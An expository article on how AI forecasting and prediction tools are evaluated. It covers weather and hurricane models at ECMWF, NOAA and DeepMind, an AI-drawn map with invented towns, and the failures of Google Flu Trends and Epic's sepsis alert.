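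The most common score for a weather model is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Meteorologists square the difference between the forecast and the true value at every grid point, average the squares and take the square root. Points near the poles get less weight because they are closer together. A second score, the anomaly correlation coefficient, compares the forecast and actual departures from the long-term average, so forecasting that the Sahara will be hotter than Norway does not raise it.

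Pathak and colleagues tested FourCastNet on the weather of 2018. By both measures it roughly matched IFS for the first three days and then fell slightly behind. In forecasts up to 48 hours ahead, it did better on some variables, including rain and wind, but it underestimated the most extreme rainfall by about 35%, compared with about 15% for IFS. Its great advantage was speed, as it could make 100 one-day forecasts in seven seconds on a single computer with four graphics processors. The team estimated that IFS would need about 3,000 computers for five minutes, though IFS would forecast at a finer resolution and with far more variables.

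Those scores are now out of date. Within two years, several AI models had lower average errors than ECMWF's physics-based model. The best known are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared all three with ECMWF's model on the weather of 2020. All three had lower errors for wind speed at almost every forecast range, and GraphCast and FuXi also had lower errors for temperature at most ranges.

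Much of the data for such comparisons comes from WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark that Stephan Rasp and colleagues introduced in 2023. It stores past forecasts from many models for the same dates, so outsiders can score them in new ways without running the models. Forecasts for a past year are not a blind test, because developers who leave 2020 out of the training data can still check how each design scores on 2020 and keep the best one. Live forecasts avoid this problem. According to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*, the centre began running outside AI models in real time in 2023. By the start of 2026 it ran four of them twice a day, including FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

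A single test year may also contain too few unusual events. Forecasts several weeks ahead rely on patterns that occur only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings high above the Arctic. Snell reports that the developers of AIFS-SUBS therefore kept five years, 2007 to 2011, out of its training data.

Even with plenty of data, a forecast can have a low average error and still be useless in a storm. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal chances, and the other town will have 10. One forecaster picks a town and predicts 30 there and 10 in the other. Half the time this is exactly right, and half the time it is wrong by 20 in both towns, so the RMSE over many storms is about 14. Another forecaster always predicts 20 for both towns and gets a lower RMSE of 10, despite never predicting the storm winds.

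A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it struck. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A network that learns by minimising squared error therefore tends to smooth out sharp features when their location is uncertain, and the smoothing increases with the length of the forecast. Conversely, a more realistic forecast may score no better. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the second version of AIFS produced less smooth forecasts and a more realistic circulation of rising and sinking air in the tropics, but that these improvements did not translate directly into better scores.

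### FourCastNet 3 and probabilistic forecasts

A better answer to the problem of the two towns is to issue several forecasts, half with the storm in one town and half in the other. Weather services have long done this with ensembles, usually by starting a physics-based model from slightly different conditions. Pathak and colleagues tried the same with the first FourCastNet by adding random noise to the starting map, although the network itself had still learned to make one best guess. The average of 100 such forecasts was more accurate than a single one after about three days for wind, but slightly less accurate in the first two days.

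In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) made the ensemble part of the training. The network receives random numbers along with the weather map, and different random numbers give different forecasts from the same starting conditions. During the main phase of training, it produced 16 forecasts at a time, and the penalty depended on all 16 together. They also replaced the transformer with a network built from operations suited to a sphere, since a flat grid distorts the regions near the poles.

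The penalty is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole set of forecasts with the single outcome that followed. For one place and time it is

CRPS = (average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of forecasts),

where the pairs include each forecast paired with itself. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasts give winds of 10 and 20 metres per second and the true value turns out to be 18. The forecasts are 8 and 2 away from it, an average of 5. The average distance over all four pairs is also 5, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If both forecasts had been 15, the score would have been 3. The second term rewards a spread of forecasts, but widening the spread too far increases the first term by more.

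This score also has a weakness because it is calculated separately at each place. Shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble at random at every grid point would leave the score unchanged, but the maps would be nonsense, with a storm's winds in one member and its low pressure in another. Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies the score to the waves that make up each map. This penalizes an ensemble with too little or too much fine detail, even if the values at each point look right.

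The developers tested FourCastNet 3 on weather from 2020, which they had kept out of training. It beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast, then the leading AI ensemble model. FourCastNet 3 produces a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on a single graphics processor, while GenCast takes about eight minutes on one of Google's chips. FourCastNet 3's maps keep realistic detail for up to 60 days, although no forecast can accurately predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

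The ensemble was also well calibrated. Forecasters check this by comparing the spread of an ensemble with the typical error of its average. If the members usually differ by 1°C but the average is usually wrong by 2°C, the ensemble is overconfident. For FourCastNet 3, the ratio of spread to error was close to 1, with slightly too much spread on the first day and slightly too little for a while afterwards. The check covered a whole year of mostly ordinary weather, so it provides little evidence about calibration for the rarest events.

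The improvements required about 90,000 processor-hours of training over three phases, compared with about 1,000 for the original, and most of those hours were on newer, faster processors. FourCastNet 3 also doesn't yet forecast rain, which the 2022 system did.

### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues tested how AI models perform on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. They used the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the models were trained, to find the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind at every land grid point outside Antarctica for each month of the year. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

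These numbers are large because one heatwave can break records several times at each of hundreds of neighbouring points. Not all of the records were dangerous, since an exceptionally mild January day also counts. Still, heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's 179 million combinations of place and time, so a model could get all of them badly wrong with little effect on its average score.

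The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. The three AI models outperform HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had the smallest errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest for forecasts a few days ahead, when warnings are most useful, and narrowed beyond five days.

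The AI models also predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they underestimated record winds. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data. A completely hard cap would make the forecast at least 1°C too cool for a heatwave that beat the old record by 1°C, and at least 4°C too cool for one that beat it by 4°C. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly depended on the margin.

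The AI models also predicted too few records in total, whereas HRES predicted about the right number. HRES did better than each AI model at every trade-off between missed events and false alarms. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, probably because they had learned from the same data. If GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both predict that a heatwave will fall short of the record, a forecaster should therefore not treat them as two independent forecasts.

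Judging models only on days when records fell favours any model that exaggerates, because a program that forecast extreme heat every day would do very well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the models on cases where the forecasts exceeded the old record, and HRES still performed better. It also did better when they tested 2018, when they defined records differently, and when they used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather run on ECMWF's live data. Two details of the design favoured the AI models. The GraphCast forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so some of the records may not have been new to it. The AI models' starting maps also included observations from up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES.

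The study did not include any version of FourCastNet, and it left out rain because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases. It tested only models that make a single best guess. Some of their shortfall in record winds may come from the smoothing that squared-error training encourages, which newer ensemble models avoid. Zhang and colleagues expect those models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and FourCastNet 3's good calibration on ordinary weather doesn't show whether it is correct.

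Some evidence suggests that AI models can do better on extremes. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that FourCastNet forecast the strongest tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. A possible remedy is therefore to train on extreme weather that a physics-based climate model has simulated but nobody has yet experienced. According to NOAA's *Change Log* (2025), its AI model's forecasts of hurricane intensity became comparable to those of its physics-based model after developers changed how errors were penalized in training. They replaced the squared-error penalty, which suffers from the double penalty, and gave different weights to different heights. This helps with blurring but does not show that the model can predict extremes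 beyond its training data. For now, Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel.

### Why AI models still need physics-based ones

Weather stations, satellites, balloons and aircraft measure the atmosphere unevenly, with large gaps over the oceans and at many heights, but a model like AIFS needs a value for every variable at every grid point. Weather services fill the gaps through data assimilation. They take a recent short forecast from the physics-based model, compare it with the new observations and adjust it until the two fit together as well as possible. The resulting map, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. Applying the same procedure to past decades produces a reanalysis such as ERA5.

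An AI weather model depends on a physics-based one for its training examples and for the analysis of current weather from which it starts each forecast. ECMWF notes that the latest ensemble version of AIFS uses no observations directly in its training. Any systematic error in the analyses can pass into the AI model, and a test against the same kind of analysis will not reveal it. Tests against direct measurements are more convincing. For instance, Clare and colleagues compared AIFS forecasts of wave height with satellite measurements and found errors about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based model.

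This dependence caused a problem in 2026, when ECMWF was preparing Cycle 50r1, a new version of its physics-based system that produced more accurate analyses. When developers started the existing AIFS from these analyses, its forecasts got worse. Errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, according to Clare and colleagues. The network had adapted to the statistical patterns of the old analyses, including their flaws, and the new analyses had different patterns.

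ECMWF could trace this fault easily, because it could run the same network from both sets of maps and compare the results. It fixed the fault by training AIFS a little further on recent analyses, including about five months of trial data from the new system. This removed the loss of accuracy except for a small one in Arctic temperatures, which probably remained because the trial data included only one winter month. The two systems had to change together, and they did so on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

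### Updating the models at ECMWF and NOAA

ECMWF developed AIFS itself and put the single-forecast version into daily operation in February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes some of the early changes to the model, including layers that keep the output within physical limits and so improve the rain forecasts. Version 1.1 corrected a fault in the precipitation forecasts in August 2025. An ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, began running on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% for surface temperature, though at a coarser resolution. Version 2 of both came with the joint upgrade in May 2026, and ECMWF tentatively planned version 3 for the end of the year.

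Retraining takes less computation than starting again. For the second ensemble version, developers kept the original training on ERA5, which took 300,000 steps, and changed only the fine-tuning that followed, which took 7,900. But retraining has to happen regularly, and ECMWF now expects that most major upgrades of the physics-based system will require an upgrade of AIFS too. Pathak and colleagues expected to train FourCastNet only once, and they were partly right, because a network can keep its original training for years, but somebody still has to do the fine-tuning and check the results.

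ECMWF tells users about such changes in advance. Before the May upgrade, it published the date and the first forecast affected, supplied test data from April and held webinars on what would change. Each forecast file also includes a number identifying the model version that produced it. A customer who relies on the forecasts for a wind farm can therefore compare the old and new versions before switching. Users of a chat model can't do this when it is updated without notice.

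On the same day, ECMWF stopped its live runs of FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. Anyone who still runs one of these models from ECMWF's new analyses has to check whether it has lost accuracy, as the old AIFS did.

NOAA instead adapted a company's model, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, by training it further on NOAA's own analyses. The resulting Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) began operating in December 2025. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the additional training helped most when forecasts started from NOAA's analyses, which fits ECMWF's experience. Adapting another organization's model also makes errors harder to attribute. A bad AIGFS forecast may come from Google DeepMind's design, NOAA's additional training or the starting analysis, and NOAA controls only the last two.

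NOAA also runs an AI ensemble with 31 members. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), it needs 9% of the computing power of the physics-based ensemble, and its forecasts stay useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. NOAA runs it alongside the physics-based ensemble and pools the members of both in a third system. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that this combination consistently beats either ensemble alone, probably because the two kinds of model make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A second AI model trained on the same historical data would probably add less.

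ECMWF shows that European flood forecasters also get both kinds of forecast on one chart, with the AIFS forecast as a separate line and the physics-based forecasts as a range. If the line falls outside the range, they know that the two methods disagree and can look into why.

ECMWF is also trying to make forecasts without any physics-based analyses. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype called AI-DOP, which learns to predict future observations from past ones. Each forecast starts from the latest 30 hours of measurements, in six-hour blocks, and can be ready within minutes of the newest ones arriving. AI-DOP began running in real time in 2026 with only some of the available instruments. Real-time data arrive late, with gaps and faulty readings, and the set of instruments changes as satellites fail or new ones are launched. In the standard system, data assimilation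 handles much of this before AIFS starts its forecast, but AI-DOP has to handle it directly.

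## Hurricane forecasts and an AI-drawn map at the US weather service

The US National Weather Service, a branch of NOAA, runs the National Hurricane Center and a network of local forecast offices. In 2025 the hurricane centre began using an AI model from Google DeepMind, and it later published the model's errors next to those of its own forecasters. In January 2026 the local office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast on a map drawn by a generative AI tool, and several towns on the map did not exist.

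### The DeepMind hurricane model

Forecasters need to predict a hurricane's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its highest sustained wind), which used to require different models. Large-scale winds steer the storm, so coarse global models predict its track well. Its intensity depends on small-scale processes near the core, which finer regional models represent better. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) presents a single model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that predicts the track, the intensity and how far the strong winds extend.

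The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and an archive of almost 5,000 past storms. The archive lists positions and wind speeds, so they had to turn it into maps before the network could use it. According to the referee reports published with Alet's *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), one map gives the probability that a cyclone exists at each point, with a smooth peak around the recorded centre, and others give the storm's properties, such as its peak wind, assuming that it exists. The network predicts these maps together with the ordinary weather, six hours at a time.

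The model's grid points are about 28 km apart, which should be too coarse to capture the core of a hurricane. The storm archive probably helps, because it records the peak wind even where a weather map would blur it. But Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why the intensity forecasts are so good at this resolution.

Like FourCastNet 3, the model produces an ensemble, which had 50 forecasts in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The larger number matters most for unlikely outcomes. A sudden strengthening with a 1% chance would appear in about ten of 1,000 forecasts, but probably in none of 50.

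DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In August 2026 it released the code and weights, including those of the version that ran during the 2025 season.

### How the model entered the official forecast

According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, hurricane centre staff and outside partners tested the AI models before anyone used them for operational decisions. During the 2025 season, as forecasters gained experience, they began to consult the AI models alongside physics-based ones while preparing real forecasts. An experimental display showed DeepMind's ensemble in orange and NOAA's AI ensemble in yellow on the same map.

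The forecasters still write the official forecast. Every six hours during a storm, they predict its position and peak wind for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. They publish each forecast three hours after its nominal starting time, before many models have finished running. For example, the noon run of NOAA's main physics-based model finishes at about four o'clock, an hour after the noon forecast has gone out. The centre therefore adjusts the model's previous run to match the storm's observed position and strength at noon.

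DeepMind's model appears in the centre's records as GDMI, which is the average of the model's ensemble after some post-processing by the centre, according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*. It counts as an "early" model, meaning that forecasters can see it before they publish. The official forecast may therefore draw on GDMI, so comparing the two does not test the model against forecasters working without it.

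### How the centre scores forecasts

After each season the centre reconstructs the path and strength of every storm, known as its best track, and compares all the forecasts with it. An average error is hard to interpret alone, because some years' storms are more predictable than others. The centre therefore also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

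For tracks, the baseline is a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give average errors for Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead in 2025. The baseline missed by 191.0 nautical miles, the official forecast by 49.2 and the DeepMind model by 41.4. (A nautical mile is 1.85 km.) The official forecast's skill was

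100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 = 74.2%,

and the DeepMind model's was 78.3%. A skill of zero means that the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative value means that it was worse. The intensity forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model were in this position. At 48 hours they were wrong by 24.3 knots on average, against 22.9 for the intensity baseline, a skill of −6%.

Skill also helps show whether larger errors in a given year were due to poorer forecasting or more difficult storms. The official 48-hour intensity error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots in 2025, 37% above the average for the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 40%, so official skill went up slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%. Cangialosi and colleagues warn that adjusting for difficulty in this way is less useful for a single storm.

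The centre compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so that a model doesn't look better because it missed harder forecasts. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, and the official forecasts left out of the comparison were harder than average. At 48 hours, the official track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 forecasts that could be scored, and 49.2 over the 135 that every model shared. DeepMind's average error of 41.4 was 16% lower than the official error on the same forecasts, but would have looked 22% lower against the full set. A model must also have been available at least two-thirds of the time to be included, since a few models with many missing forecasts could otherwise shrink the shared sample to almost nothing.

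One weakness of this method is that it counts a forecast only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for. In the reports published with Alet, a referee objected to a similar rule in DeepMind's own evaluation, saying it favours "cautious" systems that miss many storms but do very well on the few they predict. If a model wrongly predicts that a storm will die out after two days, there is no three-day position to score, so the average leaves out the failure. The referee asked for each system's hit rate as well.

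### Results from the 2025 season

The centre issued 240 official forecasts in the Atlantic, well below the long-term average of about 325. The table gives average track errors in nautical miles for the forecasts common to all the models.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic baseline | Atlantic official | Atlantic DeepMind | E. Pacific baseline | E. Pacific official | E. Pacific DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
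| 12 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 32.4 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 71.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 149.0 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 323.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that the DeepMind model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" is a fair description of the difference in skill scores, which was about five percentage points at 72 hours. The gap is larger when measured in distance, as DeepMind's error at 72 hours was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. The two were nearly equal at 96 hours, and the official forecast was a little better at 120 hours.

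In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, the official forecast was marginally better for the first day. DeepMind's advantage then grew to 27% at 96 hours, even though the forecasters' own track errors there were the lowest on record from 24 to 120 hours. The comparison leaves out the first five storms, again because the model was not yet available.

These results cover only one season. Only 59 Atlantic forecasts could be compared at 120 hours, and many were made six hours apart for the same storm, so they tend to be right or wrong together. I would not read much into a 3% difference at that range. The steady advantage between 24 and 72 hours in the Atlantic, and beyond 48 hours in the Pacific, is harder to attribute to chance.

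The official and DeepMind forecasts were closer on intensity. In the Atlantic, the official forecast was better at 12 hours (an average error of 6.1 knots against 7.1), DeepMind's was slightly better from 36 to 60 hours, and the official forecast was better again at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every range, with an error of 10.1 knots against 12.8 at 60 hours.

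The most dangerous intensity errors concern rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. People may go to bed expecting a tropical storm and wake up to a major hurricane. The centre scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. Over 2023 to 2025, official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those years, so these scores don't show whether it is better than the official forecast. One of the Nature paper's referees had separately evaluated the model's live forecasts and found that they predicted rapid intensification better than existing models did, but did not mention comparing them with the official forecast.

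Forecasters used Google DeepMind's model during Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 160 knots. Reinhart reports in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of any other individual model. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than those of all the models up to 96 hours ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, forecasters predicted that it would reach 125 knots over western Jamaica. Google DeepMind says its model helped them make this prediction. Hogsett agrees that the AI models identified the likely track and intensity very early, but cautions against judging a model by one storm and says that traditional models did better on others.

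The people who scored the model were not entirely independent of it. Google DeepMind lists Cangialosi, Martinez and Hogsett as co-authors of its paper on the model. The centre also produces the best tracks, which involve some judgement because analysts smooth out brief wobbles in a storm's path. But it scores every model with the same formula and best tracks, and it publishes the average errors, so readers can recalculate the skill scores. It also reports its own failures. For 48-hour Atlantic forecasts, it missed both its targets under a US law on government performance, which were 52 nautical miles for track and 10 knots for intensity.

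### Forecasters' judgement and the 2026 season

If DeepMind's tracks were better, forecasters could have reduced their average error by copying them. But they could not have known this at the start of the 2025 season, when the model had no live record at the centre. Even now, they have a reason not to follow the best model exactly. A model can shift its forecast sharply every six hours, and each shift may start or stop an expensive evacuation. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are confident that a change is real, even though this loses some accuracy.

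Hurricane Lowell passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows that DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for the storm, but that its forecasts jumped about much more than the official ones. The jumps made the model's forecasts harder to act on, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

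The figures for 2026 are preliminary because the centre has not yet published its verification for the season. Franklin, another co-author of the DeepMind paper, compiled data up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In these data, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and both were less accurate than a consensus method that combines several models and corrects their usual biases. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on track in mid-October.

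Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA had put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. DeepMind's forecasts came closest to the right place and, three days ahead, were within a few hours of the right time. This analysis comes from HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving the centre in 2026. DeepMind's forecasts of the storm's strength were less accurate. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, says the official forecast, which blends several models, predicted strength better (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

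Isaias was also the only one of the year's ten named Atlantic storms to become a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over as El Niño Stifles*). The 2026 results will therefore provide much more evidence about the Pacific than the Atlantic.

A model can forecast storm tracks well and intensity poorly, so scoring only tracks can miss serious errors. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model did well on tracks but was worse than the simple baseline on intensity, because it greatly underestimated strong storms. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction, so far only for the single forecast and not the ensemble. When its developers applied it to 2025 storms, it cut the intensity error by a factor of three.

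Scoring can reveal an error like this without explaining it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists are uncomfortable not knowing why the DeepMind model gets the right answer. The centre keeps both the model forecasts and the official ones, so it can at least tell whether a bad official forecast came from the models or from forecasters departing from them. Brennan's team also gives DeepMind regular feedback. But DeepMind can update its model within months or even weeks, and several versions ran side by side during Isaias, so the 2025 error figures apply only to the version that ran that year.

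### The Missoula wind map

On Saturday 3 January 2026, the Missoula office posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The map gave a 10% chance of high winds at "Orangeotild" and showed calmer weather to the south at "Whata Bod". Neither place exists, and other names on the map were misspelled or in the wrong place. *‘Whata Bod’*, a Washington Post article by Mellen, reports the agency's explanation that a local office had used AI to create the base map, the background for the forecast. That explanation places the fault in the background rather than the wind forecast. The agency did not name the tool.

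Its statement mentioned no check of the place names before the post went out. According to one press report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332*, observers who looked closely at the towns noticed the mistake. The office deleted the post on Monday, the same day that the Washington Post asked about it, and issued a corrected map. The agency called this quick, but by then the wrong map had been public for about two days and the Saturday whose winds it forecast had passed.

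The agency told the newspaper that AI is uncommon in its public material but not prohibited. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, said its policy is to label experimental products and that it tests a product rigorously before making it operational. He thought the missing label was "just an oversight". A label would have warned readers but would not have corrected the names. Earlier, in November 2025, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelled locations and the Google Gemini logo, although the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

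Staff shortages may have contributed, though nobody has shown that they were the cause in Missoula. Hundreds of employees had left the weather service in the previous year, and a short-staffed office has more reason to use a quick tool and less time to check the result.

### Checking and public confidence

The hurricane model and the map allow a comparison of procedures within one agency. They do not test a specialised system against a general-purpose one on the same task, because DeepMind's model produced a forecast and the other tool produced a picture. Two incidents are also too few to give an error rate.

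The map was much easier to check than a hurricane forecast. Anyone with an atlas could have found the invented towns in a minute, whereas nobody can check a five-day forecast until five days have passed. Yet the hurricane model went through testing, comparison with other models and review by forecasters, while the map apparently reached the public without anyone reading the names on it. This was probably because the centre saw the model as a new forecasting tool, for which it had a long-established routine, while the local office saw the map as decoration.

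A season of trials for every social media graphic would be excessive. A local office could instead draw its maps with ordinary mapping software, which takes town names from a database, or have a second person check them. The made-up name "Whata Bod" was easy to notice. If the tool had put a real town 30 miles from its true position, residents could have read the wrong forecast, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

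Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, worried that mistakes like this could make people distrust other kinds of AI, including the models that produce forecasts. Confidence in AI forecasts is already fairly low in Britain. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports on a survey of 6,000 UK adults that the Met Office, the national weather service, published in August 2026. Of those surveyed, 87.7% were confident in physics-based forecasts (30% very confident) and 49.4% in machine-learning forecasts (11% very confident). The survey didn't measure the accuracy of either method, and it doesn't show whether errors like Missoula's affect people's confidence. Edward Pope of the Met Office, who led the study, said that better forecasts will only bring their full benefit if people continue to trust them and act on them. The official US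 hurricane forecast already draws on both physics-based models and machine learning.

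## Specialised tools that failed: flu, sepsis and enzyme prediction

A narrow task makes an AI system easier to test, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it well. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States, Epic's sepsis model warned hospitals about a dangerous reaction to infection, and DeepECtransformer predicted what enzymes do. All three did well in their developers' own tests, but outsiders found serious errors in each, which they reported after delays of eight months to three years.

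### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures typically arrive about two weeks late. Google built Flu Trends to estimate the same figures sooner from how often people searched for certain terms.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues describe how the developers chose those terms. The developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and so few data points, some terms will match by chance. If only one unrelated term in a million happened to follow the flu figures closely, 50 such terms would pass. Other terms could match because people search for them mostly in winter, when flu is most common. The developers noticed that searches about high school basketball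 matched well and removed them by hand, but a less obvious winter term could have stayed in.

Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. Google revised the model that year and then made few changes until October 2013. The revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They exceeded the true level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and the following winter they reached more than double the CDC's figure. *Nature* reported this discrepancy in February 2013, about 18 months after the long run of overestimates began.

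Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than news coverage of a bad flu season, which many people blamed. The coverage could have led healthy people to search for flu, and may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it does not explain two years of overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who typed "cough" might see flu among the possible causes and then search for flu treatments, which could raise the model's estimate. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall closely with the model's errors. This evidence is indirect because Google never published its 45 terms, so outsiders could not rerun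 the model.

If this explanation is right, Google caused the distribution shift itself. Its engineers kept improving the search engine for ordinary users, with 86 reported changes in June and July 2012, and nobody adjusted the flu model to match. ECMWF had a similar problem when better weather analyses made its AI model less accurate, but it tested the model with the new analyses before switching to them and retrained it.

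The errors in Flu Trends would have been fairly easy to correct, because they followed a seasonal pattern and one week's error helped predict the next. As early as 2010, researchers had shown that Flu Trends was little better than a simple projection from the CDC's own delayed figures. Lazer and colleagues later found that such a projection, adjusted for the season, had an average error 36% smaller than that of Flu Trends. The reduction was 52% when they combined the CDC's delayed figures with Flu Trends and its recent errors, so the searches did contain useful information about flu. In a later response, *Twitter* (2014), the same researchers stressed that such failures are not inherent in projects of this kind. Google announced changes in October 2013, but Lazer's team titled its evaluation of the next season *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google stopped publishing the estimates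 in 2015.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognise sepsis while it is developing. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The model is a formula that adds up weighted pieces of information from the patient's record, and it is much simpler than a neural network.

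The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

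An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. The Michigan team set it at 6. In 100 typical stays, about seven patients would develop sepsis. The model would raise an alert for 18 patients, two of whom would have sepsis, and would miss four or five of the patients with sepsis. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a program that never raised an alert would be correct for 93 of the 100 stays, while Epic's model would be correct for 80.

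Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from different definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

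The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study that tested this. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, the model did no better than chance.

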